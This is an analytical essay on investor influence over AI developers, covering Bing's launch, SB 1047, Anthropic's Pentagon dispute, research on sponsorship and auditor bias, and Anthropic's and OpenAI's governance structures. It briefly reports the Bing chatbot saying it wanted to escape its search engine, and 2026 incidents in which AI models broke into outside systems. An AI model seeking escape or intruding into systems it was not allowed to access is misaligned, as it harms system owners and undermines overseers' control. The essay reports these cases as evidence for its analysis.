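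In February 2023 Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited group of users. OpenAI had warned that reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time, but Microsoft went ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The chatbot soon told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot's responses.

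Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the troubled chatbot months earlier. According to Semafor, Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian test or what it had learned from it. The test could have warned Microsoft about the problem. If it did, the company either missed the warning or decided to accept the problem.

In this case OpenAI urged caution, but Microsoft was in a hurry. Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to put it in, so it didn't need to persuade OpenAI to lower its standards. The joint board could restrain Microsoft only if Microsoft waited for the board's decision.

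Microsoft said in 2023 that it had used the joint review process for several models, including GPT-4. This could be true even if the Indian test went ahead without approval, because the board could have reviewed the model later. But someone who read only that statement would probably have assumed the review came before any member of the public used the model.

Microsoft's test in India is well supported, since journalists found signs of it in early 2023. The claims that it lacked approval and that OpenAI objected rest on the New Yorker's reporting. A weaker account in Windows Central linked the test to Altman's dismissal, claiming that he had failed to share information about it, but also reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer had rejected the allegations. If that account is right, Microsoft's haste in India helped cause Altman's dismissal, after which Microsoft supported him.

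### Anthropic asks California to drop a duty on cloud providers

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, follow them and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Two sections also applied to cloud providers, as an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained:

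- **Section 22604** covered customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. The operator of the computers would have had to identify them, ask what the power was for, assess whether they meant to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. It would also have needed the ability to shut the customer's machines down. Rules like these are known as "know your customer" requirements.
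- **Section 22605** would have made cloud providers and developers publish uniform prices and would have banned unlawful discrimination between customers.

In a letter dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to delete the sections on customer checks and uniform pricing. It argued that the section on customer checks "duplicates existing federal requirements" and has little to do with the safety of developers. It said uniform pricing was unrelated to preventing catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the AI and cloud markets.

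The claim about federal requirements looks overstated. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department had proposed that cloud providers verify the identities of only their foreign customers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The law firm Steptoe noted that the proposal imposed no immediate obligations. Cloud providers were already subject to export controls and sanctions, which Anthropic may have had in mind, but these weren't designed to find an American company training a dangerous model.

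Amazon and Google, which had both invested in Anthropic, would have had to carry out these checks, so deleting the section would have helped Anthropic's investors. But Anthropic also had its own reasons to object. As one of the customers, it would have been renting machines from companies legally required to be able to switch them off. Uniform prices would have applied to Anthropic's own models too, and might have made it harder for a cloud provider to give a favoured partner better terms.

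Most of the letter concerned Anthropic's own obligations. Anthropic asked for the bill to drop the proposed state regulator, limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. These requests served Anthropic's own interests, which are enough to explain why it also wanted a shorter bill, whatever a cloud provider's interests were.

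Business groups wanted to stop the bill. In their *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the customer checks would violate privacy and drive customers away from US cloud providers. Two weeks later, the Chamber and the industry groups TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the checks were "extremely intrusive and industry-killing" and that no amendment could fix the bill (California Chamber of Commerce (2024)). Google wrote separately that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup (2024).

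The digital rights group EFF (2024) also objected to the checks, but on privacy grounds. Microsoft (2023), itself a cloud provider, had promised a year earlier to support an expanded know-your-customer system for powerful AI. The fines in the final bill were small, at no more than $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for a set of related violations. Cloud providers therefore probably cared more about the administrative work and the effect on customers.

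Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's requests. They removed the pricing section and the separate regulator but kept the customer checks (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. He noted that legislators had not met several requests, including the one on customer checks, and said that the burdens were "likely to be manageable" (Anthropic, 2024). Google and the business groups had wanted the bill defeated, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

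Amodei's letter is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't simply acting for its investors. In it, Anthropic cautiously supported the bill while it still contained a provision that the cloud industry strongly opposed, and publicly disagreed with Google about the bill as a whole. A skeptic could reply that the pricing section mattered more to the partnerships and had already been removed. Anthropic's letters show exactly what it asked for, but no public record shows whether Amazon or Google had asked it for anything.

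### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, during negotiations over the US military's use of Claude, Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon thought it should be able to use Claude in any way it considered lawful. Talks broke down, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Federal law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and critics objected to applying the label to an American company over a disagreement about contract terms.

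Anthropic didn't back down, and it sued after the Pentagon notified it of the designation on 4 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures, writing that they "appear designed to punish Anthropic", since the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude instead (Fortune (2026)). A federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate case, refused to suspend the designation for defence contracts, according to AllMind's *Anthropic appeal against Pentagon blacklisting blocked by court*.

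On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A week later a senior Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

The direct cost was small. The dispute put a $200 million contract at risk, according to Invezz's *Anthropic to challenge Pentagon supply-chain risk designation in court* (2026). Even if the full $200 million had arrived in one year, it would have been about 0.6% of the $35 billion Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026. All government sales together make up less than 1% of its revenue.

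Anthropic could have lost far more than its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to stop all military suppliers from doing business with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. If the designation had forced them to drop Claude, Anthropic could have lost its sales through cloud providers, which made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. With revenue of $35 billion a year, that share is about $17 billion, more than 80 times the value of the Pentagon contract. Anthropic could also have lost much of its computing power.

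Amodei argued that the law was much narrower and applied only where customers used Claude directly in their military contracts. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to Fortune (2026). Google supported the same interpretation, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026). These statements probably helped Anthropic a great deal, because customers were unlikely to abandon Claude while two of the largest cloud companies were still selling it.

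Supporting Anthropic also suited the cloud companies, which could keep their military contracts and keep selling Claude to everyone else. AllMind's brief market summary, *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon’s supply-chain risk designation*, mentioned reports that investors including Alphabet and Amazon were "scrambling to contain fallout", but didn't specify whether they were pressing the government, Anthropic or both. Anthropic didn't give way on the two uses, whether or not these investors urged it to compromise. The dispute didn't stop Google from investing another $10 billion in April, while the litigation was still going on.

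Anthropic's refusal is a costlier signal than most of its promises. It kept to its limits after Hegseth threatened a punishment that might have cost it billions, which would have given a company that cared only about money good reason to give in. But the pressure came from a customer that Anthropic could do without. The episode is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would respond if a partner it depends on, such as Amazon, wanted it to release a model sooner.

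### OpenAI pauses training

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September, and withheld a release. Nobody has publicly reported an objection from Microsoft, Amazon or any other partner. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" in September, which suggests, if anything, that Microsoft was comfortable with the general idea.

The pauses, however, gave partners little reason to object. OpenAI kept selling its existing products, so Microsoft continued to receive its share of the revenue. A short break in training also doesn't cancel OpenAI's promise to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

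Withholding a finished model costs a partner more, because the partner loses sales. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon would lose much less from a short delay than from the damage to OpenAI's reputation if it released a model that attacked somebody's computers. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they would accept caution however much money they lost. Outsiders would learn much more from how they responded to a year's delay while a rival's model took their customers.

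### Influence used, unused and unseen

Microsoft is the only partner that clearly used its influence in these cases, and it did so without a vote on OpenAI's board. It had formal power over some decisions, because under the 2019 agreement investors who had put in most of the money had to approve major decisions such as a merger or a change of structure, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. But in 2023 it relied on its ability to hire OpenAI's staff, and in India it relied on already having the model. Rules about board seats and voting shares would not have stopped it in either case, so the lack of votes attached to Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic offers only limited reassurance.

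Amazon and Google could put pressure on Anthropic too. In March 2026 they could have stopped offering Claude until the Pentagon dispute ended, or told Anthropic to settle if it wanted more computing capacity. Nothing public suggests that they did either. This is mildly reassuring, but the three companies' interests were mostly aligned because they all wanted to keep selling Claude. Anthropic and Google disagreed more sharply over SB 1047, and Anthropic still took its own position, but a partnership can survive a disagreement over a bill much more easily than a long delay to a major product.

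Some influence may never become public. Nadella said publicly that Microsoft didn't want a seat on OpenAI's board, and without the lawsuit outsiders might not have learned that he was privately objecting to candidates for the board. Nobody has forced Anthropic, Amazon and Google to publish their messages in the same way. If partners put pressure on developers in half of all safety disputes, and one such case in ten became public, outsiders would see pressure in only one dispute in twenty and might wrongly conclude that it was rare.

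The known cases also involve decisions more than statements. Microsoft influenced who ran OpenAI and when people in India first used GPT-4, but there is no public evidence that any partner persuaded a developer to change what it said about its models' dangers. The nearest example of a misleading safety claim is Microsoft's own statement that the joint board had reviewed GPT-4.

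## Research on how financial ties affect judgement and trust

A developer's staff might slant their safety claims without any partner asking them to, which would leave no incriminating messages. Researchers have studied this kind of bias for decades in medicine and accounting, where companies also pay for much of the evidence about themselves, but much less in AI.

### Drug trials that manufacturers pay for

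Most reports of clinical trials state who funded them, so researchers can compare trials sponsored by manufacturers with other trials. Lundh and colleagues pooled such comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The review included 75 papers comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

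A review found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that a drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the shares for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%. The margins of error (1.17 to 1.37 for results, 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions) make chance an unlikely explanation. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

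Claims about side effects are the closest equivalent to AI safety claims, but the review is much less useful on them. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported favourable results on harm. Sponsored studies were an estimated 1.37 times as likely to do so, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93, so they might be more reassuring about side effects than independent studies, less reassuring, or no different.

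The Cochrane reviewers found that sponsored studies did as well as independent ones on most standard checks of rigor, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often than independent studies' conclusions did.

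Company-funded drug trials may produce more favourable results because a manufacturer can run a careful trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes internal documents, made public through lawsuits, that show companies selectively reporting favourable results and adjusting how they interpreted them. A more innocent explanation is that companies may pay for large trials only when they already have good reason to think a drug works. The review can't fully separate these explanations because sponsors aren't assigned to drugs at random.

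Publishing a trial's plan doesn't seem to stop results from favouring the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Outsiders could read the full protocol, the detailed study plan, for 88% of the 409 trials. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so the percentages of favourable results are likely to be higher than they would be for all trials.

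### Bias in good faith

Accounting is a closer parallel to AI developers assessing their own models, because auditors make judgement calls about a company that pays them. Investors rely on an auditor to check a company's accounts, but its managers choose the auditor and can replace it. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue from services other than auditing, such as consulting, often for the same clients.

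Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that most auditors who give in to this pressure don't notice. They called this "moral seduction" and described how it might unfold. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second year, the client goes slightly too far, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they did.

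They also reviewed findings that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and that having to justify a decision tends to increase bias when people know what their audience wants to hear and that audience has power over them. Both findings apply to a safety researcher who is asked to sign off on a release that the sales team has already planned.

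The paper also explains why the lack of an incriminating message is weak evidence of independence. At hearings in 2000, US regulators looked for an email or memo proving that consulting work had corrupted an audit, and the accounting industry replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore and colleagues thought the regulators were looking for the wrong thing, because an auditor with an unconscious bias has no corrupt intention to write down.

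The 2006 paper is mostly theory and a review of other research, and studies of whether consulting fees biased audits had reached conflicting results. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the idea more directly by giving 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%.

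Imagining a different employer shifted the auditors' judgement, even though nobody's income depended on the answers and the auditors had reason to be on their guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing the energy company Enron.

In a second experiment, 112 people took part in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They studied a fictional company that a panel of eight professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was close to the professors' figure. Sellers' advisers put the company's value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those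 estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to the bias in their private estimates, whether they received a fixed fee, shared in the client's gains or hoped for more work. In a third experiment, where everyone received a fixed fee, getting to know the client beforehand didn't significantly change the bias either. Each experiment had only 56 advisers, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did get more accurate reports from environmental auditors by changing who chose and paid them. Still, the results with the advisers suggest that taking away someone's shares may not make them impartial if their job is still to argue one side.

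### Evidence from AI itself

Recent studies of AI research measure companies' influence more than the accuracy of what they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers work on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It counts 1,527 company papers with an average of 78 citations each. After adjusting for topic, university papers had at most a 2% chance of being among the most cited 1%, while company papers had up to a 9% chance. Companies were even more dominant in research on safety and reliability, mainly because of their work on alignment and on testing models before release.

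This may simply be because companies have the best models and the computing power to study them, and a widely cited paper can still be correct. But it gives companies a large say in which safety questions the field works on, and research on testing before release may crowd out research on what happens afterwards. Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf make a similar complaint about the companies' public warnings.

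*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and takes funding details from their acknowledgements. Papers funded by large technology companies attracted more citations and drew more heavily on one another. If people who share a funder mostly read each other's work, they may be slow to notice a shared mistake. However, the data cover AI research in general and end before Amazon invested in Anthropic.

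The argument that financial ties bias AI research still relies heavily on evidence from other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on language technology, cites a nutrition science study in which research fully funded by industry was about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as research with no industry money. The paper also points out that a company could benefit from presenting findings with too much certainty or too much doubt. It adds that universities are vulnerable because they need companies' data and computing power.

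An AI equivalent of the Cochrane review would compare what the developer and an independent tester concluded about the same danger in each of many models. None of these three papers makes that comparison.

The break-ins of 2026, in which AI models hacked outside systems, allow a crude test of whether AI companies disclose bad news. An outsider, Transluce, revealed at least one of the cases. But OpenAI has also volunteered bad news, for example about monitoring GPT-6 Astra.

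Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. Amodei, who gave one of the most alarming interpretations of OpenAI's July incident, runs OpenAI's main rival, and his own company's models had also broken into outside systems.

Independent testers usually have less reason to favour either company, but they often depend on the developer for information. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control even outside testing, including who does it and how people interpret the results. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute don't need developers' fees, but they do need access to developers' unreleased models. A tester and a developer may agree about an incident partly because they worked from the same records.

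This evidence is very thin. There are only a few incidents, nobody has described them all in the same way, and people can compare accounts only of incidents that somebody has found. The evidence shows that developers don't always learn of problems first, or at least don't always report them first, but it can't show whether their accounts are systematically too reassuring.

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

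Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a financial tie can make the problem of bias worse. Disclosure is the usual remedy because people who know that an adviser gains from a recommendation can be more sceptical of it.

In one experiment, 147 students played a game in which they guessed the value of coins in jars. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely. The others saw it from about three feet away for ten seconds and read an adviser's suggestion before guessing. Guessers always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. The guessers knew about this conflict in one version of the game but not in another.

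The table shows the averages from Cain's fuller account, a dissertation also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accurate guesses | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
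| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Guessers who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, so they made larger errors. They also earned less, although that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain and colleagues had two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. The first is that advisers who expect people to discount a suggestion exaggerate it to compensate. The second is that advisers feel less guilty about misleading people once they have warned them. Both could apply to a company whose prospectus lists its conflicts of interest, though nobody has tested this on AI developers.

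The guessers struggled partly because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain described, 112 students answered questions about things like the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up or down, but the warnings made no significant difference.

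Students in the coin game tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes made their guesses more accurate. The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. A second study of 261 people avoided this problem by using the sale prices of real houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 on average when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. This time people who knew about the conflict discounted the advice significantly, but the effect on earnings was similar to that in the coin game.

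Other experiments have produced results more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, noted that laboratory results disagree and that feedback, penalties and professional norms might limit the harm in real life. But they argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Readers of a developer's safety report rarely have such a clear signal, particularly if the people who wrote it believe what it says.

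Disclosure also has to happen in time. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability, readers didn't yet know that OpenAI had paid for it.

### How doctors read industry-funded research

Doctors should be better than students at allowing for a financial tie, because they are trained to judge studies and regularly see who paid for them. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues tested this with 269 US specialists in internal medicine in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). Each doctor read summaries of invented trials of three imaginary drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health or gave no funder.

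Naming a drug company as a trial's funder, rather than naming no funder, lowered the odds that a doctor would rate the trial as more rigorous by 37% and the odds that a doctor would have greater confidence in its results by 29%. If half the doctors would be confident with no funder named, about 42% would be confident after seeing the company's name.

The doctors trusted rigorous trials more, whoever had paid for them. But Kesselheim told Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012) that they had downgraded industry-funded research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies", so a company that ran an excellent trial lost about as much credibility as one that ran a poor trial.

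It is hard to say whether the doctors were wrong to distrust industry-funded trials even when the trials were well designed. Cochrane's review found that sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor even when their methods look sound, which would justify some of that distrust. Kesselheim worried that doctors might ignore reliable research, and suggested that independent review of the data could change their attitudes.

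Two later experiments didn't find the same suspicion. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent Dutch psychiatrists one of four versions of an invented drug trial, and 395 completed the survey. Those who read that a drug company had funded the trial rated its credibility 4.64 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.76 for those who saw no funding statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An experiment with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence of a large effect on confidence.

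When Tijdink and colleagues asked Dutch psychiatrists whether a drug company can influence a study's results, their average agreement was 8 out of 10. The psychiatrists apparently didn't apply that belief to the trial they were asked to judge. They did, however, rate a positive result as less credible (4.29) than a negative one (5.10).

Even trained readers are inconsistent in how they judge industry studies. They may discount every one by the same amount, as in the American experiment, or not discount them at all.

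### What the public says about AI testing

Polls suggest that most Americans don't want AI companies to regulate themselves. Kalkar and colleagues report that 86% of respondents to a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if that slowed AI down. Nine in ten supported some guardrails.

In a 2025 survey by Fathom, a US nonprofit, 56% of respondents said they would entrust the design of AI guardrails to independent experts. 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that would check AI systems against set criteria, and 70% thought they would be an important first step. Fathom promotes these bodies, so it has an interest in the results. The paper summarising the polls also has several co-authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI.

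The Quinnipiac figure is more persuasive because the question included a drawback, slower AI development. But respondents give up nothing by accepting that drawback in a poll, and their answers might change if the delay affected a product they used.

Neither survey measures whether people believe a particular safety statement. Someone can want independent testing and still trust a developer's safety claims when choosing a chatbot, much as the Dutch psychiatrists distrusted drug companies in general but not the trial they were reading. The polls are better evidence of what people want from governments than of how carefully they read a company's claims.

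### Which findings apply to AI developers

The research on roles probably applies best, because deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves the same kind of ambiguous judgement that Moore's auditors faced. A developer's staff also have a much stronger connection to their employer than a few lines in an experiment could create. Staff who see their job mainly as preventing catastrophe may still lean towards alarm rather than reassurance, and Anthropic's researchers have often sounded more worried than the company does.

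The drug research is harder to apply to AI companies, partly because a favourable result is clearer for a drug. A manufacturer wants its drug to work and to cause few side effects. An AI developer can gain from warnings as well as reassurance, so a researcher would have to study the two separately.

Drug trials also leave less room to change the criteria afterwards. Researchers commonly register a trial before it starts, stating publicly what they will measure and when, so outsiders can see if they later report something else. An AI developer's safety framework names some dangers and limits in advance, but the developer can usually choose the tests, repeat them with different settings, decide what counts as passing and rewrite the framework. If bias still shows up in drug trials with published protocols, there is good reason to expect it in safety claims without them. But nobody has measured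 it, and developers' greater discretion doesn't prove that their claims are more biased than drug trials.

Outsiders can often test a released AI model within days, whereas a new drug trial can take years. A company therefore takes a risk if it makes false claims about its chatbot's everyday behaviour. Outside testing helps much less with claims about unreleased models, how staff use models inside the company, or dangers that only appear when thousands of agents work together.

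Cochrane's finding that the conclusions of sponsored studies often don't match their results suggests a practical check on AI companies. Developers usually release a new model with a long report of test results and a much shorter announcement. Readers can compare the two without knowing anything about the company's finances, and a reassuring announcement despite worrying results would be a warning sign.

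The disclosure experiments apply least directly to AI companies. They involved strangers, small sums and, in the coin game, advisers whom the guessers couldn't identify, while AI developers have reputations to protect and journalists watching them. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are also already public, so another notice about them would add little.

Cain explained that someone who learns of an adviser's conflict should rely less on the advice and more on their own information. The guessers in these experiments had at least seen the jar, but a member of the public who discounts a developer's claim about an unreleased model has no information of their own to use instead.

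## Company structures meant to shield safety decisions from investors

The experiments on auditors and advisers suggest that people's judgement favours the side they work for, even when they own none of its shares. One remedy is to give the final say over safety to people who don't work for the investors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written this idea into their legal structures. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, while at OpenAI a committee of a non-profit foundation can stop a release directly.

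### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This status makes it harder for shareholders to sue the directors for delaying a profitable model they think is dangerous, but it doesn't require the directors to delay one. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel at the time, told TIME in 2024 that it gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected its mission.

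Much therefore depends on who chooses the directors. Anthropic's five classes of shares separate the right to profit from the right to vote. The table combines NDTV Profit's and Financial Express's descriptions of the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share on general matters, adding up to 49.9% of the total |
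| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

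The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes no matter how many new Class A shares Anthropic sells, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Each founder has one vote on how to use them, so any four founders who agree can outvote all the public shareholders.

Amazon and Google together own about 28.4% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes. Even if those shares voted like Class A shares, the two companies would have only about 14% of the general votes, because the founders' share gets 50.1% before the rest are divided. The restriction would matter much more if the founders' share disappeared. It also generally ends when the partners sell their shares to an unrelated buyer, because Class N shares then become Class A shares.

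Founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they leave the company, die or sell too many shares, or if the others remove them for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, the special share starts to expire. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on KSL. An investor would then need more than one year's election to take over the board.

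### The trust and the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders and the Class A shareholders elect the other three. Two of those three are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. Anthropic had not named the third when Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in September.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Their current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the others include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety among the fields trustees are meant to know. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who understand institutions may still recognise when executives are avoiding a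 question, but they would probably need advice to judge a disputed test result.

Anthropic's trust has been slow to use its power to elect directors. TIME reported in 2024 that the trust would be able to elect three of the board's five members from that November. According to Anthropic, trust-appointed directors became a majority only later, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

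Reuters reported that Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Reuters didn't report that the committee can stop a release on its own, as OpenAI's can.

Because one shareholder, the trust, elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, which would otherwise consist entirely of independent members. Oddly, a trust created to keep executives in check has made it possible for an executive to help choose directors. The audit and compensation committees are still fully independent.

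### If the trust wanted to stop a release

Suppose that Anthropic has finished a powerful model, the trustees think it is too dangerous to release, and Dario Amodei disagrees.

The trustees would first have to know about the problem. According to TIME, they receive advance notice of "actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business". That might cover an unusually powerful model but not an ordinary upgrade with a worrying test result.

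The trustees couldn't then forbid the release or dismiss Amodei, because the trust has power only through the directors it elects. They would have to persuade those directors, who could order a delay or replace the chief executive by a majority vote of the board. If both Amodeis and the third director supported the release, a delay would need the votes of all four directors the trust elected.

The trust could replace a director who refused. This would take time, and Anthropic might release the model before the new director arrived. But Anthropic sells closed models, so a new majority could still withdraw one it thought too dangerous.

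The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors, because that power covers only the other three seats. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an earlier version of this power, under which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. It calls this a "failsafe" that protected shareholders from the trustees. The required majority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

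Organising such a vote would probably take longer than a board meeting. The trust could therefore stop one release, but it couldn't keep stopping releases if the founders and most employees were determined to go ahead. Employees also have power outside the formal rules. In November 2023, a staff revolt made OpenAI's directors take Sam Altman back.

During that revolt, Israel told worried investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. But the trust can protect the public only if its directors can overrule a popular chief executive. The trust elected a minority of the board then and elects a majority now, so investors have less reason to believe Israel's assurance and the public has slightly more reason to trust the structure.

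The same rules give a much clearer result if the founders want to delay a model and the investors don't. Shareholders can ask what a delay would cost, as six state financial officers did in November 2026, but they can't outvote the founders or elect a majority of the board. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic warned investors their interests might differ from those of the founders and the trust. The structure protects safety decisions well from investors as long as the founders are the cautious ones, but it gives the public much less protection from the founders.

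### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI's original non-profit still controls the business. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed it to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. These are called Class N shares, a name Anthropic uses for shares with almost no votes.

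The attorneys general could impose conditions because they supervise charities on behalf of the people those charities are meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

On safety and security issues, directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the company's mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same words appear in the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, which describes the rule as part of the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to balance safety against profit.

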